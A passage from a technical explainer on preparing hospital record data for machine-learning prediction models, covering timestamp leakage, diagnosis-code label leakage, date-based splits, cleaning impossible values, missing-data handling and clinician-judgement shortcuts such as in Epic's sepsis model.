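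The extracted time can also hide the delay. Albu and colleagues describe a nurse who completes a task at 09:12 and records it at 11:31, after the round. The software keeps the planned time of 08:00, so the extracted time is about three and a half hours before the entry existed. If many times in a column fall exactly on the hour, they may be planned times.

Other timestamps are too late. A laboratory may release a preliminary result, then update and validate it, and the extraction may keep only the last version with the time of the last change. The result then seems to arrive later than it did, and a corrected value may have replaced the one that doctors acted on. Most record systems do not keep a full history of changes, according to Albu and colleagues, and engineers rarely extract the history that exists. Without that history, a developer can't rebuild the record exactly as it stood at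 the moment of prediction.

*Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed* shows the combined effect at an NHS trust in the United Kingdom. The model's developers compared the data they had extracted retrospectively with the data available when the model ran on upcoming operations. Information from booking forms and preoperative assessments was 85–95% complete in the retrospective data but only 45–55% complete when the model ran. Laboratory results were 90–95% complete in both. Anyone who checked only the retrospective data would have thought the booking forms were dependable.

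### Predicting death from codes assigned after death

Diagnosis codes are the clearest example of hindsight in a hospital record. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model could predict death in hospital using only the codes from the same admission. The study used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 people in MIMIC-IV, and 8,417 of those admissions (2.0%) ended in death. It excluded vital signs, laboratory results and drugs so that any success would have to come from the codes.

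All three kinds of model had very high AUROCs on the test patients: 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest (the last two combine many decision trees). Published models that were given much more of the record had scored lower on the same data.

The most influential codes record a death, or a decision that doctors made when they expected one, so they arrive too late to warn anybody. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for palliative care by 98. The estimate for brain death is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 13 to 948, but even the low end is a large increase. Palliative care was the strongest input to the random forest, and an order not to resuscitate was the strongest input to XGBoost.

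The code for a superficial injury to the cornea was XGBoost's 17th most important input, though its role was less obvious. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document minor complaints when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code would be a sign of survival, but they did not test this explanation.

They also looked for the practice in published research. They sorted search results by citations per year and reviewed the first 100 studies that had built a prediction model on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, 50 for each version. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs. Ramadan and colleagues note that both databases come with warnings against this. MIMIC's table of diagnosis codes, *diagnoses_icd*, has no time column, and according to its documentation, the hospital bills diagnoses on discharge.

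The review covers only MIMIC. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in private hospital data, which outsiders can't inspect, but they had no evidence on this. The study also doesn't show how much worse the 37 published models would be without the codes. The researchers trained their own models on codes for both late events and old illnesses, and did not train a version on the codes for old illnesses alone.

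Codes for old illnesses can be legitimate inputs. If Keller's diabetes was coded during a stay three years ago, her doctors can see that at 06:00, so a model can use it. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model that simulates the course of intensive care patients, placed each stay's codes at discharge and took the patient's history from a problem list that clinicians documented before admission. MIMIC has no such list, so its users must rely on codes from earlier stays. Even those codes need checking, because insurers can dispute them and hospitals can revise them. If Keller came back two days after going home, the codes from her first stay might not exist yet.

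Each code on an American hospital bill carries a present-on-admission flag, which records whether the patient already had the condition on arrival. The flag can't establish what was known at the moment of prediction, because it doesn't record when anyone learned of the condition. Suppose a pathologist finds cancer in the piece of bowel that Keller's surgeon removed, and reports it on the sixth day. The coder will correctly flag the cancer as present on admission. A developer who trusts the flag would then give the model, at 06:00 on the third day, a diagnosis that no doctor had yet made. Coders also add the flag late, after they have assigned the codes, as federal instructions require.

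### How much a leak is worth

A leak can account for much of a model's apparent skill. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, predicted which COVID-19 patients would be admitted to intensive care. One of the inputs was mechanical ventilation, which usually starts after admission to intensive care and so would not usually be known at the moment of prediction. Removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the positive predictive value from 49% to 17%.

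In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) found a leak in their own earlier work. Their model predicted death in hospital for patients who had been in intensive care for 48 hours, and one of its inputs was the total length of the intensive care stay, which is not known at 48 hours. Removing that input lowered the AUROC from 0.853, a score that would not have made a reader suspicious, to 0.834. The team changed the scaling of some inputs at the same time, so it is uncertain exactly how much of the drop came from removing the leak.

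*Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs* describes a control experiment in which the developers deliberately left in measurements from after the outcome, and the AUROC rose above 0.98. An AUROC that high is a good reason to look for a leak, but a lower AUROC is not evidence that the data are free of leaks.

Some leaks barely change a model's measured performance. Lyu and colleagues found that 10.15% of the notes in their data were timestamped before they existed. When they moved every note to the time its first version was filed, the average AUROC of a comparison model changed from 0.8444 to 0.8434, about as much as it varied between two training runs. Their inputs included only the type of each note, not its text, which probably explains the small change. The text of a note can reveal much more about the outcome. *From Sentiment to Signal*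 warns that notes about comfort care or family meetings often follow a decision to limit treatment, so a model that detects such language has not predicted the death. It recommends repeating the evaluation without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay, but acknowledges that this also removes a period when a real warning could be useful.

Durations are another frequent source of leaks. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rated 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias because of their inputs, mainly due to temporal leakage. Seven final models included the number of days the catheter stayed in, although they were meant for use around the time of insertion or admission. In one study, the figure was 21 days for infected patients and 7 for the others. On the first day, staff can't know that Keller's catheter will stay in for three weeks.

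### Rebuilding the record as it stood

Ramadan and colleagues recommend that developers start by fixing the prediction time, before choosing any inputs, because a laboratory value that is legitimate for a prediction at 07:00 can be a leak for one at 06:00. The time needs to be precise, such as "at 06:00 every morning on the surgical ward" rather than "during the stay."

The next step is to rebuild each patient's record from storage times. If *s* is the time at which an entry became visible, the record at prediction time *t* contains only the entries with *s* ≤ *t*. Many inputs also need the event time, *e*. For the highest pulse in the past 12 hours, an entry has to meet two conditions:

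*t* − 12 hours ≤ *e* ≤ *t*, and *s* ≤ *t*

The first condition selects pulses from the right period, and the second removes any that staff had not entered by *t*. If the database holds several versions of an entry, the developer should use the newest one stored at or before *t*, even if somebody later corrected it.

When the storage time is missing, as it often is, Albu and colleagues advise placing the entry at the end of the period it belongs to, such as the nurse's shift, the day or the stay. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* uses a fixed safety margin instead. Its models estimate a blood value each hour without using any results of those blood tests from the current or previous hour. But if Keller's doctor could already see a result that the developer withholds, the model is trained on a poorer record than the live system will supply, and the developer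 may underestimate how well it would work.

The developer then traces each input to its source, asking clinicians and the hospital's database staff who creates it and when. This step is necessary because no statistical method can identify a leak by itself, as Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues point out. Statistics can suggest where to look, though, and Albu and colleagues propose training a trial model and checking whether any input predicts the outcome implausibly well. For instance, if a history of bloodstream infection is the best predictor of a new one, an engineer may have mistakenly counted the current infection as history.

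Albu and colleagues also suggest a replay test. The developer runs a completed stay through the preparation code as a whole, and then in steps, giving the code only the data up to each prediction time. Both runs should produce the same inputs. A difference shows that the code has used something from the future, perhaps through a faulty join or a time-zone error. But if the timestamps themselves are wrong, both runs will contain the same leak and their inputs will still match. To find that error, the hospital has to save what was visible at 06:00 and compare it later with the reconstruction.

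Finally, Ramadan and colleagues ask researchers to publish a short statement of which variables were available and when. For the invented model that runs at 06:00, the statement could look like this.

| Input | Source | Time used | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse and temperature | Ward software | Storage time | The software keeps the first time of storage |
| Laboratory results | Laboratory system | Result time | Results appear in the chart on release |
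| Drug orders | Pharmacy list with dates only | End of the day | No order from the same day is used |
| Chronic illnesses | Codes from earlier stays | When coders finalised them | Later revisions are rare |

With such a table, a doctor at another hospital could check whether booking forms or laboratory results arrive at the same point there. Many papers don't give enough information for this. The review *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* found that several studies did not clearly report when their inputs were collected.

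Correct timing is necessary but not sufficient. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) explains that an input can be available in time and still mainly reflect what clinicians already suspected. For example, an antibiotic order placed at 23:10 is available for a prediction made at 06:00 the next morning, but it may mainly reflect a clinician's suspicion of infection.

### Random splits and splits by date

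Information can also leak from the test patients into the training set during preparation, even if the developer has split the data by person. If the developer fills blank lactate values with an average over all patients, the filled-in values in the training set depend partly on the test patients. Albu and colleagues advise splitting the data before preparing it. The developer then computes the average from the training patients only and uses it to fill the blanks in both sets.

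The simplest way to choose test patients is at random. A random split gives the training and test sets a similar share of patients with the outcome, which is useful when the outcome is rare. But patients from every year end up in both sets, so the model may learn from patients treated in 2019 and be tested on a patient from 2015. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software for detecting leakage, points out that such a model can draw on information that did not exist when the test patient needed a prediction. A hospital that installs a model today will use it only on later patients.

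A split by date imitates this situation by training on earlier patients and testing on later ones. It may need a gap between the two periods, because a developer training a model on 1 January 2020 to predict death within a year could not have known the outcome of everyone admitted in December 2019. Mesinovic and Zhu (2025) recommend a split by date for studying how well a model performs over time, but *SurvBench*, their tool for preparing four public hospital datasets for research, offers only random splits.

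The dates in MIMIC-IV are shifted, so Uddin and colleagues could not split the data exactly by date and used the dataset's three-year periods instead. Their corrected model, trained on patients from 2008 to 2016, had an AUROC of 0.878 on other patients from those years, 0.900 on patients from 2017 to 2019 and 0.896 on patients from 2020 to 2022.

Reports of a model doing better on later patients are unusual, and this improvement may have come from a change in the patients. Three standard severity scores, whose rankings do not depend on the training data, also did better in 2020–2022 than on the test patients from the earlier years. The later patients therefore seem to have been easier to rank, which could have hidden some decline in the model's performance.

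Splitting admissions by date into training and test sets does not reveal a leaked input, because coders assign diagnoses after discharge in every year, so both sets contain information that was not available at the moment of prediction. Ramadan and colleagues report that they split their admissions by date and kept training patients out of the test set, and their models still reached AUROCs above 0.97.

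## Cleaning values and handling missing measurements

After the developer limits each record to what staff could see at the moment of prediction, the table still contains errors and blanks. Suppose the nurse had typed Ruth Keller's pulse as 1,120 instead of 112. The developer could delete the number and leave a blank, replace it with an estimate, or drop Keller from the data. Papers often report these steps together as "preprocessing", although they have quite different effects.

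Developers can delete impossible values, which were never true of the patient. They often have to fill gaps with numbers nobody measured, because many kinds of model can't calculate with a blank. If a record is so sparse that they would have to guess most of it, they can exclude the patient, but this changes the group of people they train and test the model on.

### Removing impossible values

Developers usually set a plausible range for each measurement and blank out values outside it, though some repair the values instead. Ho, Ledbetter and colleagues (2017), in *The Dependence of Machine Learning on Electronic Medical Record Quality*, set limits with physicians at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, and their example changes a heart rate of 1,200 to 120. That is a reasonable guess about a typing error, but Albu and colleagues advise against manual repairs and against rules too complicated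 for the live system to repeat. A rule that blanks out every heart rate above a fixed limit is easy to run live.

The range has to be wide enough for very sick patients. In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) accept heart rates from 1 to 600 beats per minute, since the rate can reach about 500 during ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. The lower limit of 1 removes every 0, including some that may record real events. Albu and colleagues point out that a 0 between two normal readings in intensive care can mean that staff were resuscitating the patient. In other data, a 0 marks an admission that belongs to no real patient.

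Some entries that look like errors contain useful information. A laboratory may report a D-dimer (a blood test for clotting) as ">7650" because its machine can't measure higher values. A program that expects a number will turn this into a blank, and the patients with the highest results will look untested. Albu and colleagues recommend keeping the 7,650.

A range check can't catch a false value that is possible, such as 102 typed for 112. If the temperature sensor on a bladder catheter slips, it may record 32 °C, which is also a correct reading for a patient doctors are deliberately cooling. Albu and colleagues suggest using only the highest temperature in each 24 hours, because a slipped sensor rarely goes unnoticed for that long. A blood sugar of 5.5 is normal in millimoles per litre but dangerously low in milligrams per decilitre, so a developer should also look for sudden jumps in a column's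 average over the years, which may reflect a change of units.

### Testing one filter at a time

Subedar and colleagues measured how such choices affect a dataset. They used roughly 46,000 admissions from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston dataset, and arranged seven vital signs from the first 24 hours of each admission in an hour-by-sign grid. They applied eleven filters separately to the unfiltered data. Seven removed out-of-range values of a single vital sign, one filled gaps, and three deleted whole admissions. For each version of the data, they trained random forests to predict stays of more than three days in intensive care and deaths in hospital.

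The heart-rate readings show how much a range check can achieve.

| | Readings | Highest | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1,158,296 | 9,999,999 | 98.6 | 86 | 9,291.5 |
| Limited to 1–600 | 1,157,789 | 459 | 90 | 86 | 24.4 |

The filter removed 507 heart-rate readings, or 0.04% of the total, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) fell from 9,291.5 to 24.4. A single reading of 9,999,999 accounts for nearly all of that drop. Its square divided by the number of readings is about 86.3 million, and the square root of that is about 9,292. The same reading raised the mean by almost 9 beats per minute and gave one patient an average heart rate of 555,652 for the day, which is consistent with averaging it with 17 ordinary readings.

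This cleaning is sound because it removed impossible readings, such as a heart rate of ten million beats per minute, without changing the median or dropping patients. The filter only removes readings, yet after averaging by patient, the filtered data contain four more patients than the unfiltered data. This difference remains unexplained.

Subedar and colleagues combine two checks to detect filters that do more than remove errors. The first compares the average of each vital sign before and after filtering, separately for patients who died and those who survived. A small shift in the same direction in both groups is probably harmless. If the average rises among those who died and falls among survivors, the filter has altered the difference between the groups that the model is supposed to learn.

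The other check is McNemar's test, which compares two models' mistakes on the same patients. It ignores patients whom both models classified correctly and patients whom both got wrong. If *b* patients were right only with the filter and *c* only without it, the test computes:

(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

With *b* = 120 and *c* = 80, the result is 40² ÷ 200 = 8. If the filter made no real difference, a result at least this large would occur about 5 times in 1,000 (p = 0.005). Subedar and colleagues propose investigating any filter with a p-value below 0.05, and they consider a filter with a p-value below 0.0001 to have changed the problem.

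The second cut-off is hard to defend, because a p-value depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the effect. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, *b* = 1,200 and *c* = 800 give a result of 80 and a p-value far below 0.0001, though the filter affects the same share of patients. The test can also miss large changes, since a filter that corrects 1,000 predictions and makes 1,000 others wrong gives a result of zero. The comparison of averages can miss changes too, because filling a patient's gaps with numbers close to that patient's own readings hardly moves any average. Subedar and colleagues describe their tools as an aid to interpretation, not a definitive test, which seems right.

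Removing all impossible vital signs made a model slightly less accurate at predicting long stays, perhaps because impossible readings were more common in one group and the model had learned to use them. Subedar and colleagues still prefer the cleaned data because no doctor would want a prediction based on an impossible heart rate.

### Deleting patients with sparse records

Of the three filters that deleted whole admissions, one removed those in which at least one vital sign had no reading for ten consecutive hours, and another removed those with no readings at all for two consecutive hours. The last removed those in which at least 10% of the 168 cells were blank or zero. The two-hour rule could remove the admission of a patient who spent two hours in an operating theatre, away from the ward's monitors.

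The 10% rule shifted nearly every average, so the remaining patients differed as a group from the original ones. Average heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation rose among patients who died and fell among survivors. The average breathing rate rose by more than Subedar and colleagues consider physiologically plausible.

The paper contradicts itself on how this affected the prediction of death. It reports in two passages that the filters that delete admissions harmed the prediction, and in one of them it calls the effect of all three filters very negative. In another passage, it reports that the 10% rule slightly raised accuracy and notably improved the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV. The passages cite the same chart and give no numbers, so at least one must misdescribe it, and the direction of the effect is best treated as unknown. Whichever direction is correct, the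 averages still changed, and a score from the reduced group would not apply to the original patients.

Deletion is nonetheless common. *Detection of rare medical events in electronic health records using machine learning*, a 2026 review, notes that most statistical software drops incomplete records by default. If each of 20 columns is blank for 5% of patients, and the blanks are unrelated to one another, only 36% of patients have a complete row (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). The review adds that deletion can bias results unless the gaps are purely accidental, although it sometimes works well for training a prediction model.

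Deleting sparse records can bias a dataset toward either sicker or healthier patients. Rusanov and colleagues found that, across a whole hospital, patients with few results tend to be healthier, so deleting their records leaves a sicker sample. In intensive care, where every patient is on a monitor, gaps may come from transfers, scans and emergencies, so deleting sparse records may remove sicker patients.

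Developers who delete patients should at least check how those patients differ from the ones they keep. Lübberstedt and colleagues removed 279 cancer patients (6.7%) who had no more than a quarter of the expected laboratory values. The removed patients were similar in age to the rest, and 20.9% of them had died, compared with 17.6% of those kept. The team reports that this difference was not statistically significant. But because the removed group is small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +8 percentage points, so the death rate could still be considerably higher among the removed patients.

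### Why a value is missing

Before filling a gap, a developer has to find out whether the value is missing from the hospital's records or only from the extracted table. Hospitals know nearly every patient's age, so if 30% of ages are blank, an engineer has probably linked the tables incorrectly. Albu and colleagues also suggest being suspicious if vital signs are missing more often in intensive care than on other wards. If a column has no gaps where some would be expected, the extraction code may have filled them without anyone noticing.

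Statisticians sort values that really are missing into three categories that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Let *x* be the value in question, such as Keller's lactate, and *z* everything else in the table. Let *R* be 1 if staff recorded *x* and 0 if they did not.

- **Missing completely at random:** the chance that *R* = 1 depends on neither *x* nor *z*. A technical fault that wipes out an hour of results is an example.
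- **Missing at random:** the chance depends on *z*, but once *z* is known, it does not depend on *x*. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, give the example of a coma score that staff record more often in intensive care than elsewhere. The ward is in the table, so it can account for the gaps.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance depends on *x* itself, or on something else that nobody recorded, even after taking *z* into account. Patients in severe pain may decline to rate their pain, so the highest ratings are missing.

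The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern. The category matters because most methods of filling gaps learn from patients who have the value. If lactate values are missing at random, tested and untested patients with the same recorded facts have similar lactate levels, so the tested patients' results can be used to estimate the missing ones.

An unmeasured lactate is the standard clinical example of a value missing not at random. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) note in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* that a clinician may skip the test because they expect a normal result. The value would be missing at random if that expectation rested entirely on the recorded pulse and temperature, but not if it rested on how the patient looked. It's impossible to tell which is true from the recorded data, because that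 would require the missing lactates. A hospital could find out by testing a random sample of the patients whose doctors had not ordered the test.

For a prediction model, it also matters whether the fact that a value is missing helps predict the outcome, which Rubin's categories do not directly address. In *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) call missingness informative if it is still related to the outcome once the recorded values are known.

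### Ways to fill a gap

As of 23:00, nobody has measured Keller's lactate. The table shows what different methods would give the model, and what the live system needs in order to do the same.

| Method | What the model receives | What the live system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filling | The average lactate in the training set | One stored number |
| Carrying forward | Her last result, if she has one | Her earlier results |
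| Model-based filling | An estimate from her age, pulse and other values | A saved filling model that runs on one patient |
| Missingness flag | A fixed number, plus a column stating "not measured" | Whether a result exists |
| No filling | A blank | A type of model that accepts blanks |

Mean filling, the simplest method, makes Keller look average, which is plausible for a routine test but less so for one that doctors order when they are worried. Developers can also fill in the mean without noticing. Ho and colleagues rescaled each measurement so that its average became 0, then entered 0 wherever a patient had no reading, which is the same as filling in the mean. They also used 0 for drugs, but there it meant that the patient had not received the drug.

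There is a clinical reason to carry the last value forward: staff measure more often when a patient is unstable, so a long gap often means that nobody expected a change. The method works well for values that change slowly. But Keller's pulse of 112 from 21:40 might still be in the model's input at 06:00, more than eight hours later. If she has never had a lactate test, there is no value to carry forward, and the developer needs a second rule.

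Model-based filling predicts a missing value from the other values, for example with a regression or a random forest. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values instead of one. The prediction model runs on each completed version of the data, and the developer averages the predictions. Statisticians developed the method for studies that estimate an effect, where filling in a single number would make the result look too certain. They usually recommend including the outcome when estimating the missing values. But the outcome is unknown at the bedside, so Gao and colleagues tried the method with and without the outcome and found no notable difference.

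These methods are difficult to run live. Digitale and colleagues report that most software for model-based filling can't save a fitted model and apply it to a new patient. One popular package can, but it recalculates part of the model at every request, which is too slow for real-time use. Some methods also rely on later measurements. The gap-filling filter that Subedar and colleagues tested averages the three readings nearest in time, including later ones. That is acceptable for a model that makes one prediction after 24 hours, but in a model that runs every hour it would leak future data into the predictions.

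A hospital that can't run the developer's method for handling missing data may use another. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) uses the term "validation bias" for the difference between a model's performance in use and its performance in a test that handled missing data differently. Published papers often don't provide enough information to judge this bias. Gao and colleagues cite a review of 16 models for catheter infections, 11 of which came with no account of how much data was missing or how the developers handled it.

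### When everyone gets the test

A missingness flag lets a model learn from the decision to test. Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients, and doctors order a lactate test for the 100 they suspect of having sepsis. Sepsis is present in 30 of the tested patients and 9 of the 900 untested patients. A model that receives only the flag, without any lactate values, learns a risk of 30% for tested patients and 1% for the others, which gives it an AUROC of 0.85.

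The hospital then adds lactate to the routine blood tests for every patient. Among 1,000 similar patients, 39 still have sepsis, so a tested patient's risk is now 3.9%. The model still assigns each of them a 30% risk, so it predicts 300 cases. Because every patient gets the same score, its AUROC is 0.5. With an alert threshold of 10%, alerts rise from 100 to 1,000 and the PPV falls from 30% to 3.9%.

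*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for cases where a change in practice alters what staff record and when, even if the patients stay the same.

A real model would also use the test result. Suppose that 40 of the 100 tested patients had a high lactate and 24 of those had sepsis, while 6 of the 60 with a normal lactate had sepsis. Of the 900 untested patients, 66 would have had a high result if tested, including 6 of the 9 with sepsis. The table compares the risks predicted by three models trained under the old policy with the actual risks under the new one.

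| Model input | Risk with high lactate | Risk with normal lactate | Cases predicted among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only | 30% | 30% | 300 |
| Flag and result | 60% | 10% | 153 |
| Result only, with untested patients filled in as normal | 60% | 1.6% | 78 |
| Actual risk under the new policy | 28% | 1.0% | 39 |

The model without a flag performs best under the new policy, but it was less accurate under the old one. There, it predicted a 1.6% risk of sepsis for tested patients with a normal lactate, when 10% of them had it. Including the flag would have corrected that estimate. All three models, including the one without a flag, overestimate the risk for patients with a high lactate, because every high value in the training set came from a patient whom a doctor already suspected of having sepsis.

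### Should a model use missingness as a signal?

The argument for flagging missing measurements is that a model will also encounter gaps when it is in use. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (2024) points out that training records reflect how patients really use a health system, so they resemble the records available after deployment. Kobayashi and colleagues add that discarding the pattern of missing measurements does not remove its influence and may bias risk estimates. Flags are also simple to compute and easy to reproduce in a live system.

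Gao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for flags because they studied measurements that were missing from real patient records. They used 21 inputs to predict infections within seven days for 30,862 periods in which patients at the University Hospitals Leuven had a catheter. Flagging missing values and replacing them with a fixed value gave an average AUROC of up to 0.782, compared with 0.776 for filling in the median or most common value and 0.768 for estimating missing values by regression. Combining flags with a more elaborate method reached at most 0.783.

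Flags therefore performed best, but by 0.006 over one of the simplest alternatives. The test also favoured flags, because all the records came from 2012 and 2013 and the team split them at random, so recording habits were the same in training and testing. Gao and colleagues warn that those habits can change. If managers start requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check, a missing tick will no longer mean what it used to. One of the model's inputs, the drug ciclosporin, was rarely ordered at Leuven after 2017.

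Digitale and colleagues left flags out of their comparison because of this fragility. They used records of 886 children on ventilators in San Francisco to predict whether doctors would successfully remove the breathing tube. They filled every gap to create a complete dataset, then deleted values from it in 300 different ways so they could check how accurately each method replaced them. Carrying the last value forward replaced the deleted values most accurately and generally gave the best predictions. The amount of missing data affected performance more than whether values were missing at random.

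Months can pass between measurements outside intensive care, so their result may not hold there. It may also somewhat overstate how well carrying forward works, because the researchers had used similar methods to complete the data. However, carrying forward still did best on values that had not originally been missing.

A developer who wants to keep a model from using missingness has to do more than leave out the flag column. Mean filling produced the least accurate numbers, yet decision-tree models using it predicted the removal of the tube almost as well as those using carrying forward. Mean filling did worse in a linear model. This is probably because a tree can single out a number that recurs exactly. If every untested patient is given a lactate of 1.83, that number works as a hidden flag. Subedar and colleagues replaced their remaining blanks with 0, so their models could have learned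 from gaps in the same way.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data*, also found that filling in missing values more accurately does not necessarily improve prediction. They compared eight methods on three datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of values. Two model-based methods came closest to the true values, but their AUROCs did not differ significantly from those of plain median filling. Adding flags to median filling produced modest gains on some datasets and none on others.

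Simulations like these provide little evidence about flags, because a program deleted the values and no doctor decided whether to test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not resemble selective test ordering. Much of the older research has the same weakness. *Moving Beyond Medical Statistics* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 46 studies of methods for missing data in health records. Of these, 29 simulated values missing completely at random, which is rare in hospitals.

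The Munich cancer model provides some evidence, based on gaps that occurred in real records, against letting a model use which values are missing as a signal. Only 43.1% of the possible laboratory values were present, ranging from 86% for creatinine to about 12% for some blood-cell measurements. Lübberstedt and colleagues estimated all the missing values with a separate model and marked every value as present, so the prediction model could not tell which tests a doctor had ordered. Retraining without this step made little difference in Munich but substantially lowered performance on two American datasets. That fits the idea that patterns of missingness transfer poorly between hospitals, but the benefit may have come from the estimates themselves.

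Flagging missing values also requires enough patients in each category. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) describes an index of ten measurements in 707 patients. The researchers tried treating "missing" as a third category alongside "healthy" and "unhealthy", but some categories contained too few people to test the approach by the usual method of dividing the patients into five groups.

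Language models pose a different problem because a text that lists only the available results omits the tests nobody ordered. Kobayashi and colleagues had language models estimate the risk of death for 500 coronary care patients from laboratory tests in the first 48 hours. Labeling each absent test "not measured" was not enough for the models to use the information. Explicitly telling the models what missing tests can mean improved their estimates. Including example patients also helped, but sometimes made the models overconfident.

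On this evidence, flags are easiest to justify when a model will be used in the hospital that supplied its training data and the rules for ordering tests there are stable. They are riskier in a model meant for many hospitals. A developer can train the model with and without flags and report both results. If the gain is as small as it was in Leuven, it may not be worth the risk that the model will suddenly fail when a test becomes routine.

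### Standard preparation pipelines

Many researchers use a ready-made pipeline instead of making each of these choices themselves. MIMIC-Extract, which Wang, McDermott and colleagues published in 2020, is widely used for MIMIC-III and offers a broad set of prepared inputs. Subedar and colleagues compared it with their own pipeline, running both in their standard configurations, and found that models performed about equally well on the output of each. They could not easily compare the effects of filtering because the two pipelines offer different options.

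A shared pipeline makes results easier to compare. As Mesinovic and Zhu note, two papers on deaths in MIMIC-IV may differ in their patients, time windows and methods for filling in missing values, so a higher score may not come from a better model. Their pipeline, SurvBench, prepares every dataset in the same sequence. For intensive care data, it removes stays of less than 24 hours and averages measurements over four-hour windows. It drops any measurement present in fewer than 1% of the windows and records which values are missing. It then carries earlier values forward and fills the remaining gaps with averages from the training set.

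Mesinovic and Zhu describe these defaults as reasonable but not neutral. Averaging over four hours hides shorter swings in heart rate. The 1% rule can discard a rare but informative test. In a sepsis cohort, however, they suggest that the limit may need to be higher, to exclude a rare test that is highly predictive because it is ordered for the diagnosis.

The SurvBench pipeline can't undo earlier processing of its source data. It counts 62.8% of the measurements over time as missing in eICU, 7.2% in MIMIC-IV and none in HiRID, a dataset from an intensive care unit in Bern. The HiRID figure is zero because SurvBench uses a version in which the publishers had already filled gaps by carrying earlier values forward. SurvBench therefore marks every HiRID value as present, including those that nobody measured.

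## Testing whether a model detects illness or the clinicians' response to it

Suppose a model scores Ruth Keller for sepsis at 23:30. At 23:10, the doctor ordered a blood culture, a lactate measurement and an antibiotic. Those orders are already in her record, so using them is not leakage. A high score would be correct, but too late to prompt a doctor to see her, since one has just done so.

Test orders reflect what clinicians suspect, and a model can score well from that information alone. On the invented ward in the previous section, a model whose only input was whether a lactate test had been ordered had an AUROC of 0.85. An hour before the doctors ordered those tests, its AUROC would have been 0.5. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang and colleagues treat this dependence on clinicians' judgement as a separate problem from leakage.

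### Predicting death from a list of charges

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, asked how well a model could perform using only clinicians' actions, without any measurements. They call a record entry "clinician-initiated" if it exists because a clinician decided to do something, such as prescribe a drug, refer the patient or order a test outside the usual routine. The result of a test is not clinician-initiated. If a doctor orders troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) for a patient with chest pain, the order reflects the doctor's suspicion of a heart attack, while the troponin level reflects the state of the heart.

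The study covered 42.9 million admissions of more than one day at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. A neural network received demographic data, some details known at admission, and a list of what the hospital charged for on the first day. The list for one heart attack patient includes two troponin tests, two blood cultures, a chest X-ray and aspirin, but no test results. The table compares the network's AUROC with that of an earlier published model that used notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

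| Outcome | Charges only | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The full record seems to have removed more than half of the charges model's errors, since an AUROC of 0.89 means that a model ranks 11% of pairs wrongly, against 5% for an AUROC of 0.95. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues consider these results close, and the charges model did have a handicap because its data gave dates but no times. A patient admitted at 23:30 contributed half an hour of charges, while the full-record model had 24 hours of data. The two models also had different patients, and the full-record model had only two hospitals to learn. Demographic and admission details accounted for most of the charges model's performance, and a patient's age is not a clinician's decision. The study therefore shows that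 a model can predict death well without a single measurement, but not that the full-record model got its performance from clinicians' orders.

The researchers proposed using their figures as a minimum that a model should beat before its developer claims it can guide decisions about individual patients. The figures come from a model that uses only data on what clinicians did.

### The first Epic sepsis model

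Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Epic fitted it to records from three health systems. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists its inputs as demographics, chronic illnesses, vital signs, laboratory data, procedures and drugs, including antibiotics.

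The labels used to train Epic's sepsis model came from billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model at Michigan, objected that this trained it to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Patients whose sepsis everyone missed would have counted as not having it.

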